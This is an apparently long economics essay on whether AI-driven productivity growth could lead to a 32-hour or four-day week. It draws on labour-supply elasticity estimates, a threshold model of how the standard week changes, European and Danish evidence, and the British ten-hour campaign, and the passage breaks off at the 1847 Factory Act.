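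Wider adoption alone would not save enough time for a four-day week. If every American worker used generative AI and saved as much time as today's users do, the savings would be 5.5% of work hours, a little over a quarter of what is needed. Using AI for more of each job could save more time. According to the FRED Blog, people use generative AI during 6.3% of work hours. Since they save another 2.2%, work that now takes 6.3 hours would have taken about 8.5 without AI, so AI cuts the time for the tasks it helps with by roughly a quarter. At that rate, it would have to help with nearly four-fifths of all work, compared with about 8% now, to free a fifth of the week. The remaining tasks are probably less suited to AI than the ones people chose first, though better tools could offset this.

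The American series is too short to forecast when it will reach 20%. It would take about 35 years if it keeps rising by half a percentage point a year, or about eight if it keeps growing by a third each year, as it has on average since late 2024. In the first two quarters of 2026 it rose only from 2.16% to 2.17%.

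## How much productivity growth it takes before people want shorter hours

When output per hour and pay have risen together, people have usually kept most of the gain as money and taken a small part as time. Economists estimate that part at about a tenth to a fifth. A four-day week needs a 25% rise in productivity if workers take the whole gain as time, but between a threefold and a tenfold rise if they behave as they have in the past.

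### What a pay rise does to the hours people want

A household with one earner who works 40 hours a week at $30 an hour brings home $1,200 a week. If pay rises by a quarter, to $37.50, the household would bring home $1,500 a week at 40 hours, or the same $1,200 at 32 hours.

An hour off used to cost $30 in lost pay and now costs $37.50, which is a reason to work more (the substitution effect). But the household also earns more for the same hours, and the last of the extra dollars may be worth less to it than a free Friday afternoon. This income effect is a reason to work less.

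An ordinary pay rise combines an income effect, which tends to reduce hours, with a substitution effect, which increases them, so theory alone can't predict which way hours will go. If the household won a lottery that paid $300 a week and the wage stayed at $30, only the income effect would operate, and the earner would probably cut hours. If instead the wage rose to $37.50 but the government took a flat $300 a week, however long the earner worked, the household could just afford what it bought before by working the same hours. Only the substitution effect would remain, and the earner would work more.

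### The Boppart and Krusell model

For decades most macroeconomists assumed that the income and substitution effects of higher wages cancel out exactly, so that hours stay constant however rich people get. King, Plosser and Rebelo set out the standard version in 1988. It fits American data since the Second World War, in which hours per person have hardly changed.

Boppart and Krusell (2016) argue in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* that those decades are the exception. They found that hours per person fell by 0.46% a year across 25 countries between 1870 and 1998, and by 0.40% a year after 1950. The later rate is more reliable because the earliest figures for every country except Britain are extrapolations.

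They then asked what preferences would make hours fall at a steady rate while productivity, consumption and investment all grow at steady rates. They proved that only one family of utility functions fits. A utility function is a formula for how much people value different combinations of spending and work. In this family, people dislike an hour of work more as they get richer.

The simplest member of the family, which the economist Thomas MaCurdy proposed in 1981, shows how this works. Utility is

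*c*^(1−σ)/(1−σ) − ψ*h*^(1+1/θ)/(1+1/θ)

where *c* is consumption and *h* is hours. The number σ sets how quickly extra spending loses its value, θ sets how readily hours respond to pay, and ψ scales the unpleasantness of work. A worker on wage *w* keeps adding hours until the value of what one more hour's pay can buy, *w* × *c*^(−σ), no longer exceeds the strain of that hour, ψ*h*^(1/θ). If wages are the only income, *c* equals *w* × *h*. Substituting that in, hours turn out to be proportional to *w*^(−*v*), where *v* = (σ − 1)/(σ + 1/θ).

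If σ is 1, *v* is zero and the two effects cancel. If σ is above 1, doubling consumption more than halves the value of another dollar. An hour's work then buys twice as much but is worth less to the worker, so hours fall.

For the whole family, when productivity and pay rise by a factor of *G* along a path of steady growth, hours change by a factor of *G*^(−*v*) and consumption by a factor of *G*^(1−*v*). So *v* is the hours elasticity, the percentage by which hours fall when productivity rises by 1%. It is also the share of productivity growth that people take as free time. If productivity grows by 2% a year and hours fall by 0.4%, both rough averages, then 1.02^(−*v*) = 0.996 and *v* is about 0.2.

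Some support comes from a study of American households, rather than national trends, by Heathcote, Storesletten and Violante. Boppart and Krusell point out that the study's estimates imply a *v* of 0.184.

With a *v* of 0.2, the household whose hourly pay rose by a quarter would cut its week from 40 hours to about 38.25. Its income would rise from $1,200 to about $1,435, so it would give up about $65 of the $300 it could have gained by still working 40 hours.

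### How long a 32-hour week would take

For the working week to fall from 40 hours to 32, productivity must rise by a factor of 1.25^(1/*v*). If *v* is 0.2, that factor is 1.25^5, or about 3.05. Productivity would take 56 years to grow that much at 2% a year, 28 at 4% and 12 at 10%. Weekly pay would by then be 2.4 times its starting level, because workers take four-fifths of the growth as money.

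Other estimates of the elasticity are weaker, and small differences matter because the elasticity enters as an exponent. *Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work* (Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues, 2025) compiles hours and output for 48 countries and nine regions from 1800 to 2025. It puts the elasticity at about 0.15, with a range from 0.12 to 0.18. The 0.18 comes from comparing each country with its own past. The method exaggerates the link because productivity is output divided by the same hours figures, so records that overstate hours also understate productivity. This bias is probably small, since world productivity rose 24-fold over the period.

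Andreescu and colleagues also write that people used 35–40% of the productivity gain for leisure. They mean that output per person rose about 15-fold when it could have risen 24-fold, so it ended up nearly 40% lower than it might have been. The effect looks much smaller as a share of the growth rate, about 15% of which went to leisure.

Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Average Hours Worked Lower in Richer Countries?*, tried to separate the effect of pay from that of taxes and government transfers, which are larger in rich countries. Adults in the richest third of countries work an average of 19 hours a week, counting those without jobs, compared with 29 in the poorest third. The researchers attribute about 71% of the pattern to income effects and estimate a wage elasticity of 0.10, meaning that hours fall about 0.10% for each 1% rise in wages. Boppart and Krusell cite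 an older comparison of 18 countries by Winston (1966), in which hours fall about 0.107% for each 1% rise in GDP per person. At that rate, GDP per person would have to rise eightfold for hours to fall by a fifth. Since people would be producing it in a fifth fewer hours, output per hour would have to rise tenfold.

| Basis of the estimate | Hours elasticity | Rise in output per hour needed | Years at 2% | Years at 4% | Years at 10% |
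|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers take every gain as time | 1.00 | 1.25 times | 11 | 6 | 2 |
| Long-run trend in many countries | 0.20 | 3.1 times | 56 | 28 | 12 |
| World data since 1800 | 0.15 | 4.4 times | 75 | 38 | 16 |
| Pay effect, separate from taxes | 0.10 | 9.3 times | 113 | 57 | 23 |
| Winston's 18 countries | 0.097 | 10.1 times | 117 | 59 | 24 |

American history best fits the middle of the table. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), American output per hour rose about sixfold between 1930 and 2007, and annual hours per worker fell by about a fifth between 1929 and 2000, the same proportion as a cut from 40 hours a week to 32. The dates don't quite match, but these figures imply an elasticity of about 0.12, so the United States needed roughly twice the growth that a *v* of 0.2 would require.

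The right-hand columns are far outside historical experience. The fastest sustained growth in output per hour that Andreescu and colleagues record is 4.4% a year, in East Asia between 1990 and 2025, and most of that came from China catching up with richer countries. No country at the frontier has grown at 10% a year, so nobody knows whether tastes that took generations to become apparent would take effect over 12 years.

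There are two more reasons to think these waits are too short for the working week. The estimates cover all paid hours, so they include time taken off as holidays or earlier retirement. If half the reduction came in those forms, the elasticity for weekly hours would be 0.1 instead of 0.2, and the wait at 2% growth would double to 113 years. Andreescu and colleagues also find a substantially smaller elasticity after 1980. They suggest that free time may be worth less to people who already have two days off a week and several weeks' holiday than it was to people working 60-hour weeks, though they put more weight on the decline of unions.

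### The United States after 1945

The post-war United States is the hardest case for the model to explain. Output per hour grew by about 2.2% a year, so with *v* at 0.2, hours per person should have fallen by almost a quarter between 1950 and 2013. But Boppart and Krusell found no significant trend among Americans aged 15 to 64.

Hours per person combine two trends. Hours per worker outside farming fell by about 0.2% a year between 1970 and 2015, while the share of people with jobs rose steeply as women took paid work. The fall in hours per worker supports the model's prediction that hours decline as productivity grows, more than it supports the predicted size of the decline. With productivity growing at around 2% a year, it implies an elasticity of only about 0.1.

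They offer other possible reasons for the flat total. The Reagan tax cuts raised after-tax pay for an extra hour of work, and the baby boomers reached the ages when people work most. Median wages also grew very little from the late 1970s, while average productivity kept rising. Workers whose pay doesn't grow have no extra income to trade for free time, so the model would predict flat hours for most of the workforce.

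Boppart, Krusell and Olsson (2017), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, later tried to reproduce the American record in a simulation. They modeled households that differed in age, sex, children, skill and wealth, matched them to American data for 2008 and ran the model back to 1960. It reproduced both the fall in men's hours and the rise in women's. However, they assumed that paid work was about 5.5 times as burdensome for women in the 1960s as in 2008, and that the burden declined smoothly in between. Because they did not measure that burden, the simulation shows that the model can fit the American record but does little to test the model.

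In a simulation that assumed no further change in women's circumstances, average hours declined through 2060. Women with young children were the first to leave work. Much of the fall could therefore come from people giving up jobs, which would leave the full-time week unchanged.

Gethin and Saez (2026), in *How Much Does the World Work?*, dispute the premise that people work less as they get richer. They collected labour-force surveys from 160 countries and found no evidence that hours fall with economic development among adults aged 20 to 59. In the United States, this group averaged about 30 hours a week in 1900, counting people without jobs, and averages almost the same today because men's hours fell about as much as women's rose. The young and the old do work less in richer countries, but national income no longer predicts their hours once Gethin and Saez account for schooling and pensions.

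This is a serious objection to any claim that households as a whole want less paid work as they get richer. It matters less for a forecast of the standard week, because the fall in men's hours came from shorter hours on the job. Women's employment also cannot rise indefinitely, so if its rise has hidden a preference for shorter hours, that preference should show up in hours per person over the next few decades.

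Free time may have changed even while total paid hours stayed flat, because some work moved from the home to the market. But the time saved on housework was modest. Time diaries that Andreescu and colleagues assembled for North America and Oceania show that women's paid hours have risen by more than their domestic hours have fallen since the 1960s.

### Why Europeans work fewer hours than Americans

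Output per hour in Germany, France and Sweden is now about the same as in the United States, according to Andreescu and colleagues. Yet the average German worker works about a quarter fewer hours a year than the average American worker, so productivity alone doesn't determine hours. In the Boppart and Krusell model, productivity would have to triple to reduce hours by even a fifth.

*Why do Americans Work so Much More than Europeans?* (Prescott, 2004) attributes most of the gap in working hours to taxes. In the early 1970s western Europeans worked more than Americans, and their tax rates were closer to American ones. As European taxes on an extra hour's earnings rose, the reward for working that hour fell. Governments returned much of the money as transfers and services, so households did not have to work more to make up for lost income. Prescott found that marginal tax rates account for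 most of the differences in hours among the G7 countries, with Italy in the early 1970s as an exception.

Prescott's tax explanation requires hours to respond strongly to take-home pay. Alesina, Glaeser and Sacerdote (2006), in *Work and Leisure in the United States and Europe*, knew of no within-country study that found men's hours nearly that responsive. In their panel of countries over time, the effect of taxes disappeared once they controlled for unions or labour regulation. Gethin and Saez report the same result from a much larger set of countries. The timing also fits Prescott's explanation poorly, because European hours were falling faster than American hours before 1913, when taxes were low.

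Taxes could still be part of the explanation. Countries with high taxes also tend to have strong unions and strict rules, and Alesina and colleagues concede that a simple comparison between countries can't separate their effects. Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and colleagues think taxes and transfers may be the main reason hours differ among rich countries, even though income effects dominate between rich and poor ones.

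Alesina and colleagues attribute the gap in working hours between the United States and Europe mainly to unions and regulation. Only about a quarter of the gap in hours per person between the United States and either France or Germany came from a shorter normal week, and some of that reflected part-time work. The rest came from more weeks off and fewer people in jobs. They estimate that legally required holidays explain 80% of the difference in weeks worked between employed Americans and Europeans, and 30% of the difference in total hours. When unemployment rose after the 1970s, European unions also pushed for work-sharing, which shortens everyone's hours to avoid layoffs.

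Alesina and colleagues argue that a day off is worth more when friends and family have the same day off, so one person's shorter hours make free time more attractive to others. They estimate that this feedback can at most double the response of hours to taxes or pay, which is too little to support the tax explanation. But because of it, many people might like a shorter week if everyone had one, even though they would not choose it alone. The evidence for this is thin. Countries that legislated more holiday became slightly happier, but Alesina and colleagues warn against basing policy advice on that finding.

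Inequality may also keep American hours long. Linda Bell and Richard Freeman argue that long hours help people move up the pay scale, and that moving up is worth more where pay is more unequal. Huberman and Minns found a similar pattern before 1900, when wider pay differences within occupations in the United States, Canada and Australia went with longer hours. Samuel Bowles and Yongjin Park suggest that people also work longer to match the spending of a richer group. If neighbours' spending rises as fast as one's own, a pay rise leaves a household feeling no better off, and much of the income effect is lost. An AI boom that enriched a minority could therefore make other people want to work longer.

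Cheap entertainment gives people a reason to work less. In the theory in *Endogenous Working Hours Overlapping Generations and Balanced Neoclassical Growth* (2023), technical progress raises wages and also brings new goods that people enjoy in their free time, which makes an hour off more valuable. This may have contributed to the long decline in hours everywhere. It is less helpful in explaining why Americans work longer hours than Europeans, since both can buy the same televisions and games.

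The evidence that institutions affect working hours is strongest for unions and holiday law, with some role for taxes. Differences in institutions have changed annual hours by as much as several decades of productivity growth would, but more through holidays and part-time work than through the standard full-time week.

### If AI raises output but not pay

All the timelines above assume that hourly pay grows as fast as output per hour, but AI could change that. *Labor supply when productivity keeps growing* (Boppart, Krusell and Olsson, 2023) extends the assumption into a far future in which hours fall towards zero while hourly pay keeps rising and workers and owners keep stable shares of income.

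In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI pushes wages up by raising output per worker, and pushes them down by taking over some of what workers did, which reduces labour's share of income. Wages rise overall if the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can substitute AI for people, is below about 3, and fall if it is above. Even when wages rise, income shifts towards the owners of capital. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that firms may also cut jobs or pay if demand for their products doesn't grow.

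For workers who live on wages, the relevant growth rate is that of pay. If pay keeps growing at the latest American rate of 0.7% a year and *v* is 0.2, a 32-hour week would be about 160 years away. In the model, a 20% pay cut would make a 40-hour worker want nearly 42 hours.

Unlike higher pay, income from shares or public payments makes people richer without raising the pay they lose by taking an hour off, so only the income effect remains. The parameters in Boppart and colleagues' American simulation (σ = 1.7, θ = 0.5) give an idea of the difference. Suppose output per hour grows by 2% a year, hourly pay stays flat, and every household receives an equal share of the extra output as a payment. Households with no other income would then want a 32-hour week after about 25 years, when the payment had reached half their original weekly earnings. If the same growth had arrived as higher pay,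 it would have taken 60 years.

Studies of lottery winners provide a check on the simulation. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) cites research in which winners in Sweden reduced their earnings by about 10 cents for each dollar of unearned income, and winners in the United States by about 50 cents. The simulation implies a cut of about 40 cents, closer to the American figure. For the earner on $30 an hour, going from 40 hours to 32 means giving up $240 a week. That would take an unearned income of $480 a week, or about $25,000 a year, on the American estimate, and $2,400 a week on the Swedish one.

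The two estimates also imply opposite responses to an ordinary pay rise. With θ at 0.5, the income and substitution effects cancel when people give up about 33 cents of earnings per unearned dollar. The American figure is above that, so higher pay would shorten hours, while the Swedish figure is below it, so higher pay would lengthen them. Esposito and Zhang chose a σ of 0.6 for their model of AI, which is within the range of the lottery studies. If pay and consumption rise together, that value implies slightly longer hours, whereas Boppart and Krusell infer from the historical record that hours fall. More than a century of falling hours per worker is better evidence of the direction than a chosen parameter, but rules and bargaining, rather than tastes, may have produced the fall.

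A payment would have these effects only for the people who received it. If a small group owned most of the AI capital, its members might work less, while an employee with flat pay and no shares would have no reason to. Governments could spread the gain through taxes and transfers, and how they did so would affect hours. An equal payment to everyone would not change what people earn from an extra hour of work. Withdrawing a benefit as earnings rose, or raising taxes on wages to fund it, would reduce what they earn from that hour and push hours down further. Payments that depend on not working, as many pensions do, mostly shorten careers, so they could cut a country's total hours substantially without changing the full-time week.

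## Why the normal week changes in steps

If pay grows by 2% a year and workers want to take a fifth of that growth as free time, the hours they want fall by about 0.4% a year. On a 40-hour week that is roughly ten minutes a year, but almost nobody has a contract for 39 hours and 50 minutes. Most employers offer a few standard schedules, and for several reasons it is hard for one worker or one firm to depart from them alone. The gap between the hours people want and the standard week can therefore widen for decades before the standard changes.

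### The cost of moving alone

Some employment costs, such as training, health insurance and payroll administration, are about the same for someone who works 32 hours a week as for someone who works 40. Suppose a firm needs 160 hours of work a week, pays $30 an hour and spends another $300 a week on each employee whatever their hours. Four people working 40 hours cost it $6,000 a week, and five people working 32 hours cost $6,300. To keep the cost at $6,000 with five people, the firm would have to cut the wage to about $28 an hour, so each would work a fifth less than someone on 40 hours but earn a quarter less.

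People also need to be at work at the same time. Two colleagues who take different weekdays off are both there on three days out of five. If five colleagues each take a different day off, the whole team is never in together, but if they all take Friday off, they are all in on the other four days. A firm that closes on Fridays has the same problem with customers and suppliers that stay open.

Overtime law reinforces the standard. In the United States, employers must pay most hourly workers time and a half above 40 hours a week, so at $30 an hour the 40th hour costs $30 and the 41st costs $45. The rule discourages longer weeks but gives employers no reason to go below 40 hours, and the fixed costs discourage shorter weeks.

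Asking for shorter hours can also damage a career. Managers often can't see how hard someone works, so they may treat long hours as a sign of commitment. A worker who asks for 32 hours while everyone else works 40 risks losing a promotion as well as a fifth of their pay. If everyone worked 32 hours, that schedule wouldn't make anyone look less committed than their colleagues.

### Who sets the hours in Danish jobs

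Danish tax records offer unusually good evidence that employers and unions shape jobs more than individual workers do. *Adjustment Costs, Firm Responses, and Micro vs. Macro Labor Supply Elasticities* (Chetty, Friedman and colleagues, 2011) uses 17.9 million annual records of wage earners from 1994 to 2001. In 2000, Danes paid a top tax rate of roughly 63% on earnings above 267,600 kroner, then about $45,000, so they kept about 30% less of each extra krone above that threshold than just below it. If people could choose their hours freely, many would stop at the threshold, and an unusual number of incomes would cluster there.

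Chetty and colleagues counted how many more people had incomes near the threshold than a smooth curve would predict. Among employees, the excess was 0.81 times the number normally found in a 1,000-kroner band, compared with 18.4 times among the self-employed, who set their own hours. Part of that difference reflects tax evasion, which is much easier for the self-employed. Even without it, the self-employed changed their income by about 0.14% for each 1% change in the share of extra income they kept after tax, compared with about 0.01% for employees.

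The jobs on offer followed the tax position of the typical worker. Schoolteachers' salaries clustered tightly at the threshold, even among teachers whose large tax deductions meant they did not start paying the top rate until they earned at least 20,000 kroner more. Chetty and colleagues argue that school districts offer only a few combinations of pay and hours, because they have to coordinate classes, and that these suit the majority. A second threshold affected only the 2.7% or so of wage earners who paid the maximum tax-deductible pension contribution. Some of them found jobs that put them at that point, but other workers showed no tendency to cluster there. If the same holds for free time, a wish for shorter hours will change the jobs on offer only once many workers share it.

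The tax records contain earnings but not hours, so they can't prove that people clustered by working less. In *Constraints on Hours within the Firm*, Labanca and Pozzoli (2022) used Danish records of hours worked around a 2010 tax reform. Workers' hours responded to changes in their own taxes only in firms with looser constraints on hours, where coworkers' hours changed too. However, moving to a more flexible firm tends to mean lower pay, since Labanca and Pozzoli found in *Hours Constraints and Wage Differentials across Firms* that firms with stricter constraints pay more.

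### Why days off are worth more when people share them

Marginal Revolution's *Coordination Failure in Work and Leisure Makes People Poor and Unhappy* (2016) compares the working week to a city because economic activity clusters in time as well as in space. Free time clusters too, because most of what people do with it involves other people.

Young and Lim (2014), in *Time as a Network Good*, used two American datasets with more than half a million respondents and found that the unemployed look forward to the weekend much as workers do, even though they have every day off. Parker (2014), in *Happiness spikes on weekends, even for the unemployed*, reports that emotional well-being rises by about 15% at weekends and that the unemployed get about three-quarters of the boost that workers get. Workers' time with family rises from three and a half hours a day to almost seven, and people who spend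 the weekend alone get very little of the boost.

Some of the weekend's value is probably relief from work itself. *Weekends and Subjective Well-Being*, which uses the same Gallup poll as Young and Lim, finds weekend effects twice as large for full-time workers as for the rest of the population. *How Was the Weekend?* finds much smaller effects for workers who trust their workplace and whose boss acts like a partner. A Friday off that no one else shared would provide relief from work just as well. These studies also compare people who differ in many ways, so they can't show how much someone would give up for a shared day off.

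French public holidays allow a better test. Employees get a paid day off when a public holiday falls on a weekday and nothing extra when it falls at the weekend, so their number of days off varies by chance from year to year. The self-employed get no paid holidays. *The Value of Leisure Synchronization* (Georges-Kot, Goux and Maurin, 2022) used surveys from 2013 to 2019 to compare self-employed people living with an employee with those living with another self-employed person. When the employee got an extra day off, about 30–40% of the self-employed partners took the same day off without pay. They did not make up for it by working more at other times, and the effect disappeared if the other partner had retired. Many people therefore value a shared day off more than a day's income.

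Shorter hours for one group can make others want them. The French 35-hour law cut the hours of the employees it covered by an average of two a week. *Worktime regulations and spousal labor supply* (Goux, Maurin and Petrongolo, 2014) found that husbands of women covered by the law then worked about half an hour less a week, although wives barely responded to their husbands' cuts. *Following the Crowd* (Georges-Kot, Goux and Maurin, 2017) found that extra time off for French workers with children also made workers in other households want more time off.

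### How many people want different hours

Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, found that 33% of EU workers wanted fewer hours in 2024, up from 27% in 2015. Another 56% were content with their hours, leaving about a tenth who wanted more. In a survey of more than 4,000 German employees by the country's union confederation, DGB (2025), only 40% had the hours they wanted and 7% wanted longer ones. The union IG Metall (2025) puts the share who wanted to work less at 53%, and *Rund 4 Stunden pro Woche*, an article in the trade publication PTA IN LOVE, reports that they wanted to cut an average of 4.2 hours a week.

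Survey answers about working hours depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Die Bereitschaft zu längeren Arbeitszeiten ist hoch* (Schäfer and Stettes, 2025), from the employer-funded German Economic Institute (IW), reports that 77% of employees could imagine working longer under the right conditions. That is much weaker than wanting longer hours, and each side has a reason to prefer its own wording. ifso, a research institute at the University of Duisburg-Essen, finds that German men and women would on average give up income to work less, so the wish for shorter hours isn't only a wish to work less for the same pay.

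American evidence points the other way. *Work Hours Mismatch* (Lachowska, Mas and colleagues, 2024) uses payroll records of hours and wages in Washington State, rather than surveys, to infer workers' preferences from the employers they chose to move to. On average, hours were about 15% away from the level workers would have chosen, and it would have taken a 12% raise to make up for the difference. Most of the mismatch came from too few hours. Prime-age workers valued an hour of their time at only 50–60% of their wage, so they would have worked more at the same rate. The problem was worst in low-wage jobs, especially in shops, restaurants and hotels. Salaried office workers, whose jobs are more exposed to AI, may feel differently, but the study shows no sign of a large unmet demand for shorter weeks among Americans in general.

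### A threshold model

A small model can illustrate how a gradual change in the hours people want to work produces a sudden change in the standard week. Its numbers are assumptions, chosen to make the mechanism easy to follow.

Let *D* be the weekly hours that the average full-time worker wants and *S* the standard week. Both start at 40. *D* falls by 0.4% a year, while *S* stays put until someone changes it. The weekly loss to each worker from the mismatch is

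*L* = *a*(*S* − *D*)²

where *a* is a constant. The loss grows with the square of the gap because the free time lost to the first unwanted hour is worth only slightly more to the worker than the pay for it, while each further hour costs more in lost free time. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour and, income effects aside, would want to work 0.5% more for each 1% rise in pay. In the utility function that Chetty and colleagues use, working four hours too many costs this person about $14 a week and working eight too many about $65. Few people would change jobs for $14 a week. Chetty and colleagues make a similar calculation for the Danish threshold, where ignoring a 30% drop in take-home pay costs a worker only about 2% of their spending.

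The standard moves to *D* when the loss exceeds *C*, the cost of switching per worker per week, spread over the years that people expect the new standard to last. Suppose that takes a gap of four hours, so *C* is 16*a*, or about $14. Then *D* has to fall to 36:

40 × 0.996^*t* = 36, so *t* = ln(0.9)/ln(0.996) ≈ 26 years

The standard week stays at 40 hours for 26 years, then drops to 36 in a single step. The next step, to 32 hours, comes 29 years later.

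The wait between steps depends on how fast desired hours fall and how much a switch costs. If workers take a fifth of any pay growth as shorter hours, the three columns below correspond to pay growth of about 1%, 2% and 4% a year.

| Cost of switching | Gap needed | Years to first step, *D* falling 0.2% a year | 0.4% a year | 0.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 5.7 hours | 76 | 38 | 19 |
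| As in the example | 4 hours | 53 | 26 | 13 |
| Half | 2.8 hours | 37 | 18 | 9 |
| A quarter | 2 hours | 26 | 13 | 6 |

The wait for the next change in the normal week halves if productivity grows twice as fast. Halving the cost of switching shortens the wait by only about 30%, because the gap needed to trigger a change is proportional to the square root of that cost.

A four-day week complicates this because it cuts eight hours at once. Suppose 32 hours is the only alternative to 40. When *D* reaches 36, workers are equally far from both and gain nothing by switching. At 35, the loss is 25*a* with a 40-hour week and 9*a* with a 32-hour week, so switching gains them 16*a*, just enough to cover the cost. *D* reaches 35 after 33 years, and the 32-hour week arrives about 22 years sooner than it would in two steps. The new week would be three hours shorter than workers wanted, but at 2% growth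 their hourly pay would have nearly doubled, so they would still take home about 55% more than at the start.

The four-hour threshold may be too low. *Gewünschte Wochenarbeitszeiten abhängig Beschäftigter* (Pfahl and Unrau, 2025) charts the actual and desired weekly hours of German employees from 2015 to 2023. Throughout that period, men wanted to work 4.0 to 4.7 hours less than they did, yet Germany had no general step in its normal week. Either switching costs are higher than the example assumes or people overstate how much they would cut their hours. The American findings raise a different problem, since *D* is above current hours for many low-wage workers.

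### What makes a switch cheaper

A law can make it easier to switch to a shorter week because it applies to competing firms at the same time. No employer loses customers to a rival that stays open on Fridays, and workers get the same day off as their friends and family. If the law also lowers the number of hours at which overtime starts, hours beyond that point cost employers more. An industry-wide agreement has much the same effect on competing firms, but a plumber gets less from having Fridays off if their children are still at school that day.

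A crisis lowers the cost of switching to a shorter week, because schedules are already disrupted and employers may not have enough work for a full one. In the model, *D* reaches 37 after about 19 years. If a crisis at that point cut the cost of switching by a little under half, the step would come seven years early, and the shorter week would remain afterwards because switching back would also cost money. A dominant employer can have a similar effect on a smaller scale, as Ford did with its five-day week, because suppliers and firms competing for the same workers have a reason to follow.

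The same forces can bring longer hours back. In the model, the loss depends on the size of the gap between the standard week and the hours people want, whether the standard is too long or too short. If a slump cut the standard from 40 hours to 32 when workers wanted 38, the six-hour gap would cause a loss of 36*a*. That exceeds the switching cost of 16*a*, so the standard would rise again once there was enough work. American factory hours rose after the 1930s, and Kellogg, the cereal company, went back from six-hour shifts to eight.

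Governments can also lengthen hours by law. PTA IN LOVE reports that Germany's coalition parties agreed to loosen the eight-hour day despite the survey answers. IW (2026) recommends lower taxes and social contributions so that extra work pays better, but acknowledges that politicians can influence weekly hours only indirectly, because employers and workers negotiate them.

### Could hours fall without a step?

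Flexible and remote work may make a step unnecessary. If people can cut their own hours, or finish early at home without anyone noticing, average hours can fall gradually while the standard week stays the same. Europe already offers some evidence of this. German employees averaged 34.6 hours a week in 2023, fewer than in 2012, and full-timers' hours also fell (Kümmerling 2025, *Individuell weniger, aber in der Summe mehr*). The German employment research institute IAB (2025) puts the part-time share at a record of almost 40%. The share of European employees working more than 48 hours has fallen from 19% to 11% since 2005 (Eurofound, *Good news on job quality for expanding European workforce*), and Eurofound regards hybrid work as permanent.

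Workers who can choose their own hours still face disadvantages if they shorten their week alone. Part-timers may lose pay and promotions, and a day off is worth less when nobody else has it. In Parker's account, Cristobal Young says flexible time is good for an individual but bad for groups. Belgium has offered employees a compressed week of ten-hour days, but fewer than 3% of firms have staff who use it, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. This is only weak evidence of low demand for shorter hours, because many people would dislike a ten-hour day.

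In the German survey, men's actual week fell from 42.8 hours to 41.4 between 2015 and 2023, but the week they wanted fell from 38.8 to 37.0, so the gap grew from 4.0 hours to 4.4. Women's actual hours rose from 34.2 to 35.0 while the hours they wanted fell from 31.9 to 31.2, so their gap grew from 2.3 hours to 3.8. Hours can clearly fall without a step, at least for men, but both men and women still work longer than they say they want to.

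Drift could still delay a step, because the people who most want shorter hours are the most likely to arrange them individually. If individual cuts absorbed half the fall in desired hours, the gap in the model would grow half as fast, and the first step would come after about 53 years instead of 26.

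## How the ten-hour day was won

In the threshold model, a law or a slump makes the standard week easier to change. Both were present when British textile mills adopted the ten-hour day. Parliament passed a ten-hour law in 1847, when many mills didn't have enough orders to run for ten hours. The campaign had lasted 17 years, and it took another six to stop mill owners evading the law. American workers began campaigning earlier but waited about thirty years longer for a limit that employers had to obey.

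### Britain's first limits

British cotton mills generally ran for 70 to 80 hours a week until 1831, according to the economist Nassau Senior's *Letters on the Factory Act* (1837). In Yorkshire's woollen mills, which no law covered, children often worked about 13 hours a day, not counting meals.

Manchester's cotton spinners petitioned Parliament for shorter hours in 1818, but the movement took hold only in the autumn of 1830. Richard Oastler, a Yorkshire Tory, published letters comparing children's work in the mills to slavery, and mill workers in Yorkshire and Lancashire organised Short Time Committees to demand a ten-hour day. Hutchins and Harrison trace the twenty years of bills and evasions that followed in *A History of Factory Legislation* (1911).

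Parliament first responded in 1831 by limiting workers under 18 in cotton mills to twelve hours a day and 69 a week. Michael Sadler, another Tory, then introduced a bill to limit them to ten hours a day. Sadler soon lost his seat, and Lord Ashley took over the bill, but the government replaced it with its own measure.

The government's Factory Act of 1833 kept the twelve-hour limit for under-18s and extended it to most textile mills. It also limited the youngest workers, eventually all those under 13, to nine hours a day and 48 a week. Its main innovation was to appoint four government inspectors who could enter any mill. Earlier laws had depended on workers to testify against employers who could dismiss them.

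The twelve-hour limit changed less than it seemed to, because few mills had been working longer. Harbor notes in *Why was legislation to improve factory conditions enacted between 1833 and 1850* that a Royal Commission had just found hours were "seldom less than eleven and scarcely ever more than twelve". By 1840 Leonard Horner, a factory inspector, thought about nine-tenths of mills obeyed the limit. The children's limit was much harder to enforce. England had no compulsory registration of births until 1837, so inspectors relied on doctors' certificates of age, and one Glasgow boy made a business of obtaining certificates and selling them to other children.

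In 1844 Parliament placed women under the same twelve-hour limit and cut the children's day to six and a half hours. Ashley nearly won a ten-hour limit in the same session. MPs backed it in principle by nine votes, but within days they rejected both the ten-hour and twelve-hour limits, so the government had to bring in a new bill.

### Stopping the engine

Few MPs were willing to limit the hours of grown men, whom they regarded as free to make their own contracts. But men over 18 made up only 26.5% of textile workers in 1850 and could not run a mill alone, so if everyone else had to go home after ten hours, the machines would probably have to stop. Opponents understood this. The free-trader Richard Cobden told MPs in 1846 that limiting young people's hours meant "stopping the engine" for everyone, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

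Senior thought spinners were using the cruelty stories as a cover for raising their wages. He was hostile to the campaign, but the campaigners' resolutions partly support him. A meeting in Leeds in 1831 deplored the harm to children and also argued that a limit on hours would create jobs for unemployed men.

The 1833 Act frustrated this plan, because owners could employ two sets of children in turn and keep the men working. So from 1841 the campaign concentrated on women's hours. Some delegates wanted women out of the factories altogether, and later critics suspected that this was the purpose of the whole campaign. But women and girls over 13 made up 55.9% of textile workers in 1850 and 57.0% in 1856, so there is no sign that women were pushed out.

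Most mill workers had no vote, so they needed allies in Parliament. Tory reformers such as Ashley saw protecting the poor as a duty of their class. Other Tories enjoyed embarrassing the manufacturers, who were attacking the Corn Laws, the tariffs on imported grain that kept landowners' incomes high. Some manufacturers also supported the campaign, including John Fielden, a cotton mill owner who eventually took the ten-hour bill through Parliament. Many who opposed ten hours still wanted an effective law of some kind, because a firm that obeyed the limit lost business to rivals that ignored it.

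### The 1847 Act and the relay shifts

Fielden's bill of 1846 proposed eleven hours a day for a year and then ten. It failed by 203 votes to 193. The prime minister, Sir Robert Peel, argued that Britain should first see how it fared under free trade. Peel's government fell soon afterwards, and Lord John Russell, who had voted for the bill, replaced him. In 1847 the bill passed its second reading by a majority of 108.

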